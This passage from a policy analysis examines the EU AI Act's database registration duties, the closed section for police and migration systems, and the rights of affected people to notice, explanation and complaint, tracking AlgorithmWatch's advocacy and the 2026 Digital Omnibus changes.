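| A benefits agency's fraud score (high-risk) | The agency's name; the purpose, place and period of use; the system's logic; the people affected; the results of the impact assessment | The provider's entry, with the system's purpose and basic logic; the agency's name; summaries of its assessments |
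| A town hall's mail sorter (not high-risk) | A similar entry, with the results of an impact assessment if there was one | Nothing |
| A private employer's hiring tool (high-risk) | The same information as for the benefits agency | The provider's entry; the employer's name only if it registers voluntarily |
| A police tool for assessing the risk of reoffending (high-risk) | The same information as for the benefits agency | Nothing |

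The Act gives the public the most information in cases like the benefits agency's. A claimant can find out that the agency uses the system and read a summary of the risks it expects. Only the market surveillance authority receives the full fundamental rights impact assessment, so what the public learns depends on how much the agency puts in the summary. A summary that says only "No significant risks identified" would be of little use to a family accused of fraud.

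Job applicants can find out less. The database will list hiring tools and the companies that made them, so researchers can study which products are on the market, but an applicant cannot look up whether the firm that rejected them uses such a tool.

Few people will mind that a mail sorter goes unregistered, but authorities also don't have to register more consequential software that falls outside the high-risk category, such as a fraud score that officials calculate from hand-written rules. AlgorithmWatch's 2023 amendments referred to AI systems rather than ADM systems, so they would have covered such a score only if legislators had kept the broad definition of AI that AlgorithmWatch was defending at the time.

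### The closed section for police and migration

Under Article 49(4), high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems, are registered in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems have access. These entries also contain less information than the public entries for a benefits agency's systems, because the provider leaves out the description of data and logic, and a police force does not enter the summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

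Whether a system goes in the closed section depends on its type as well as on who uses it. A police force that buys software to rank applicants for desk jobs has to register it publicly, because such software falls under the employment category of Annex III.

Germany set out the case for secrecy in its comments to the European Union's Council in 2022, describing a fear that disclosing every AI system the police use or develop would help outsiders assess what a police force can do. They could look for gaps or compile profiles of individual countries. The concern is reasonable, because a smuggling network would want to know which borders have automated document checks.

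AlgorithmWatch replied that transparency matters most in these areas. Police and border officials can take away someone's freedom, and the people they deal with often already face discrimination and have few ways to defend themselves. An asylum seeker whose application a system has marked as doubtful would struggle to find out that the system exists.

The security argument justifies secrecy about some systems and some details, but not about a whole area of government. Publishing that a police force uses software to estimate the risk of reoffending would hardly help anyone to reoffend. Germany raised a narrower exception in its comments on a different article, on monitoring systems already on the market. It asked whether a member state could withhold publication in individual cases where confidentiality required it, which German security authorities favoured. The same rule for the database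 would have made the police give a reason for each omission.

The final text still improves on the Council's version, which would have exempted police and migration authorities from registration and so left supervisors without a central list too. Data protection authorities can now see which systems exist and decide which to inspect. Systems used solely for national security remain outside the Act and its database. Müller had warned in 2022 that governments could use such an exemption as a pretext for using systems the Act would otherwise prohibit.

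### Registering the systems that providers exempt

The 2024 text required providers to register even systems they exempted from the high-risk category under Article 6(3). Each entry had to state the system's purpose, the condition for exemption the provider relied on, and a brief summary of the provider's reasons.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this duty as part of the Digital Omnibus. Providers would still have had to document their decision and show it to a supervisory authority on request. The Commission considered registration disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk, and estimated that abolishing it would save each company about €100.

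That saving is small compared with what the public would have lost. An authority can ask for a company's documents only if it knows that the system exists. If a benefits agency uses a file-summarising program that its provider has exempted as merely preparatory, the provider's entry is the only public trace of the program. Without that entry, a company could exempt its own product and nobody outside the company would have a chance to disagree. The entry does not name the agency, but a journalist who finds the program there can ask agencies whether they use it.

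The Commission had a point, since many of these systems will be as harmless as their providers say and each entry takes someone's time. But if an entry costs €100, it hardly seems a serious obstacle to selling software to governments.

Parliament and the Council kept the duty in the amendment they adopted in July 2026, but reduced the information that providers have to publish. Citizens will therefore learn less about an exempt system than they would have under the 2024 text.

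### No duty to register before December 2027

It is unclear whether the Commission has the database running as of December 2026. This makes little practical difference for now, because authorities do not yet have to enter anything in it.

The registration duty in Article 49 has nothing to apply to until 2 December 2027. It covers only systems in Annex III areas, and the rules that determine which of these are high-risk, or exempt, apply from that date. The wording of the postponement could cause confusion, because the European Commission's proposal delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 49 is in Section 5. Read literally, the proposal would have kept the original starting date for registration, 2 August 2026.

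Many systems will appear in the database even later because of the exemption for existing systems. A fraud score that a benefits agency already uses may be missing until August 2030, and an older hiring tool may never appear.

AlgorithmWatch has meanwhile taken its original demand to the German government. In a policy paper on transparency registers, AlgorithmWatch (2025) criticised the EU database for missing most uses of AI and making exceptions for law enforcement and border control. In March 2026, when the German parliament was considering the law that implements the AI Act, Sombetzki (2026) recommended a mandatory federal register for all authorities on AlgorithmWatch's behalf. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, would supervise the register.

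## What can a person do who is affected by an AI decision?

From December 2027, employers, banks and authorities that use a new high-risk AI system to help make decisions about people will have to tell them so. Anyone harmed by such a decision will be able to demand an explanation. Anyone can already complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act. But the Act creates no right to sue the company or office that made the decision, so people who want compensation or a new decision must rely on other laws. In August 2021, AlgorithmWatch asked for easily accessible, affordable and effective remedies for groups as well as individuals.

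### What the draft left out

Article 52 of the Commission's draft required companies to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot or when software was reading their emotions. The draft had no equivalent requirement for high-risk systems. A bank's customer would have learned that the assistant on the website was a machine, but not that another program had scored the loan application. The draft also gave the customer no right to an explanation and no procedure for complaining. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) criticised a "complete lack of procedural rights for individuals".

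This follows from the product-safety model. Someone who buys a faulty kettle can take it back to the shop, but a loan applicant didn't buy the scoring software and has no contract with its maker.

AlgorithmWatch did not think data protection law could make up for this, partly because Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover decisions in which a human plays a real part. Müller added that AI systems use data about some people to make predictions about others. A hiring program might learn from the careers of past employees that people with a certain kind of CV tend to leave early. Data protection law gives an applicant rights over their own data, but does not protect them from the consequences of the program's use of past employees' data.

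According to EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), which AlgorithmWatch helped to draft, equality law also has gaps. It covers a limited set of characteristics, and people who suspect indirect discrimination by an automated system often struggle to find evidence.

The GDPR has since proved fairly strong where it applies. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, describes the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case. An algorithm had judged a woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain why, partly on the grounds of trade secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. However, the ruling concerned automated decisions, so it does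 not close the gap that most worried AlgorithmWatch.

### From "effective remedies" to a list of rights

The published summary of the 2021 submission did not specify what an effective remedy would be. AlgorithmWatch and nine other organisations specified this that November in a joint statement, EDRi's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). The statement gives the number of signatories as 114, and a later count gives 123.

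The signatories wanted deployers to notify people about every high-risk system used on them. The notice would name the operator, state the system's general purpose, mention the right to an explanation and link to the system's entry in the EU database. The signatories also wanted people to be able to ask for an explanation of any decision made with the help of a system covered by the Act, whatever its risk level. People could also go to court to enforce a right not to be subject to prohibited or non-compliant systems. Public-interest organisations could file complaints, each of which would trigger an investigation.

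The amendments of May 2022 added a right to representation and the right to take the deployer or the supervisory authority to court. In her evidence to the German parliament that September, Müller asked for much the same rights. She specified that people should get an explanation whether or not a human was involved in the decision, and that organisations should be able to complain on their behalf. None of these texts discussed cost again, although complaining to an authority is usually much cheaper than going to court.

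Parliament's lead negotiators included a right to complain in their draft report of April 2022, which AlgorithmWatch welcomed as "key". In the position it adopted in June 2023, the European Parliament (2024) put the right to complain in Article 68a, the right to take the authority to court in Article 68b, the right to an explanation in Article 68c and the duty to notify people in Article 29.

| Right | Civil society (2021–22) | Parliament (2023) | The Act (2024) |
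|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | All high-risk systems; operator, purpose, right to an explanation, link to the database | Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people; purpose, type of decision, right to an explanation | The same systems; the article itself requires only the fact of use |
| Explanation | Any system within the Act's scope | High-risk systems; the system's role, the main parameters and the input data | Annex III systems except critical infrastructure; the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
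| Complaint | Individuals and public-interest organisations; the authority must investigate | Individuals and groups; the authority must report on progress and outcome | Any person or organisation; the authority must take the complaint into account |
| Court action against the authority | Yes | Yes, including when it fails to handle a complaint | No provision |
| Court action against the deployer | Yes | No provision | No provision |
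| Right not to be subject to unlawful systems | Yes | No provision | No provision |

### The conditions in the final Act

Article 26(11), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers only to tell people that they are "subject to the use" of a high-risk system. Parliament's details about purpose and type of decision ended up in Recital 93, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A recital helps courts interpret the law but does not impose a duty by itself. For systems used in law enforcement, the EU's data protection directive for the police applies instead, and it lets governments delay or withhold information, for example to protect an investigation.

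The right to an explanation has more conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must have based its decision on the system's output, and the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, which is an easy condition to meet because it depends on their own view. EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

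The GDPR therefore takes precedence over Article 86 for fully automated decisions. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. But the decision does not have to be fully automated, so a benefits claimant can use Article 86 even if an official signed the decision after reading the fraud score. AlgorithmWatch had wanted the same in 2022, though for more systems. BEUC says it "successfully called for" the right in Article 86.

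The final Act's complaint provision is broader than Parliament's text in one respect. Under Article 85, quoted in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, any natural or legal person with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded* that complainants need not show a specific interest. AlgorithmWatch could therefore file a complaint in its own name about a system that has never affected its staff.

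Neither Parliament's position nor the final Act includes two of civil society's proposals: a special procedure for public-interest organisations, under which a complaint would have led to an investigation, and an explicit right to representation. Article 85 only requires authorities to take complaints into account in their market surveillance and to handle them under their own procedures. They do not have to tell the complainant what happened.

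The legislators justify leaving out court remedies in Recital 170. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems, and the right to complain adds to these. This is a reasonable answer for a benefits claimant, who can usually appeal against an official decision whether or not software was involved, but it is less convincing for a job applicant, who may receive only a short rejection email.

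The Act extended the EU's directive on representative actions to cover breaches of the Act, so approved organisations can sue businesses on behalf of many consumers. This could help people whom a lender has scored unlawfully, but probably not job applicants or benefits claimants, who are not normally acting as consumers.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose that in 2028 a logistics company receives 400 applications for an office job. A new program scores the CVs, and a recruiter reads the twenty with the highest scores. The other 380 applicants get a standard rejection, and one of them wants to know why.

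The company should have told all 400 applicants that it was using the program. Article 26(11) does not specify how or when, so the company might mention the program in a long privacy notice that few applicants read. If the company says nothing, the applicant will probably never find out, because private employers do not have to register their use of such systems. The duty would not apply if the program had first come onto the market before December 2027 and its design had not changed significantly since. It also would not apply if the provider had validly exempted the program from the high-risk category, although that is unlikely for software that profiles applicants.

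An applicant who learns about the program can ask the company for an explanation. Which law applies depends on what the recruiter did. If nobody looked at the 380 rejected applications, the decision was arguably fully automated and the GDPR applies. If the recruiter checked them all with the scores in view, the applicant probably needs Article 86 of the AI Act. The applicant can't tell from outside which happened, so it makes sense to cite both.

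The company may reply that other candidates matched the requirements better, but this is true of almost every rejection, and BEUC argues that it would not be enough. Drawing on the Court's GDPR rulings, BEUC says an explanation must let people recognise a possible infringement and decide what to do about it. Article 86 sets no deadline, and BEUC wants official guidelines to require deployers who think they owe no explanation to say why within a short, fixed time. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked.

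The applicant can next file a complaint, but needs grounds to believe that someone broke the AI Act. An unfair rejection does not necessarily break it, but failing to notify applicants would, as would assigning oversight of the program to staff who lack the competence or authority for it. The applicant is unlikely to know about the staff unless the explanation disclosed the problem.

The complaint may also fall under two supervisors. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider if the same company developed both the program and the general-purpose AI model it is based on, while the national authority remains responsible for the employer. The AI Office may act on complaints under Article 85 but does not have to.

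If an authority finds a breach, it can order changes or impose a fine, but the applicant gets neither the job nor any money from this. To get compensation, the applicant would have to sue under the GDPR or national equality law. Perhaps the program marked people down for gaps in their CVs, which could disadvantage women who had taken time off to look after children. To show this, the applicant would need to know that gaps affected the score and how the other 399 people fared, but the company has that information.

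### Employees

AlgorithmWatch wanted workers to know what a system at work was for and how it was meant to achieve that purpose. Article 26(7) only requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at the workplace, that they will be subject to it. A warehouse worker would learn that software allocates shifts, but the article does not entitle the worker to know whether the software favours people who never refuse overtime.

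The Act does not provide for co-determination either. Parliament had wanted employers to consult workers' representatives with a view to reaching an agreement, but the negotiators reduced this to a duty to inform. The labour law scholar Johanna Wenckebach had criticised the drafting process for apparently not considering collective solutions. AlgorithmWatch's *New study on AI in the workplace* (2023) argued that legislation such as the draft Act would not be enough, and that employers must include employees when they introduce AI systems. Governments may still give workers stronger rights, so works councils keep whatever say national law gives them.

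### Supervisors and equality bodies

All these rights depend on authorities having the time and knowledge to enforce them. The Commission expected each member state to need 1 to 25 full-time posts for supervision, which Müller called clearly insufficient. The final Act requires authorities to be independent, to have adequate resources and to employ people who understand both AI and fundamental rights. This is close to what AlgorithmWatch asked for, but each government decides how much funding is adequate.

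The Omnibus also changed Article 77, which concerns public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the 2024 text, an equality body investigating the logistics company could have requested documents from the company directly and informed the market surveillance authority. Under the new text, it requests them from the market surveillance authority, which must, if necessary, obtain them from the provider or deployer "without undue delay".

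EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and their partners called this disappointing in their joint position of June 2026. They expect delays and weaker independent oversight, especially of systems used by police and migration authorities. The change has some advantages, because companies deal with one authority, which now has an explicit duty to cooperate with the equality body. Equality bodies also keep any direct access they have under other laws. But those without such access must now wait for another office, which may be short of staff.

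### Data for researchers

AlgorithmWatch's demand for a legal right to data for public-interest research failed. The Act gives supervisors, but not academics or journalists, access to data and documentation. Academics and journalists will be able to see in the public part of the EU database that a benefits agency uses a certain fraud score, but not the scores or decisions they would need to test whether the system treats single parents worse than other claimants. The EU's Digital Services Act does give approved researchers access to data, but only from the largest online platforms and search engines.

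### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the duties to notify affected people and workers, along with the rest of Article 26, until December 2027. It did not postpone the right to complain or the right to an explanation. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu and *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, both give 2 August 2026 as the date the right to an explanation starts to apply.

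In practice, it is still very hard to demand an explanation under Article 86. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify them as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant might argue that the list is clear enough without those rules, but would then face the exemption for systems already in use.

People can already use the right to complain in some cases, because other parts of the Act apply. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists these as the bans on certain practices, the transparency rules, the duties for general-purpose models and the rules on AI literacy. A job applicant can therefore complain now about interview software meant to read emotions, since the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. But an applicant rejected by a CV-scoring program this month has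 to rely on the GDPR and equality law.
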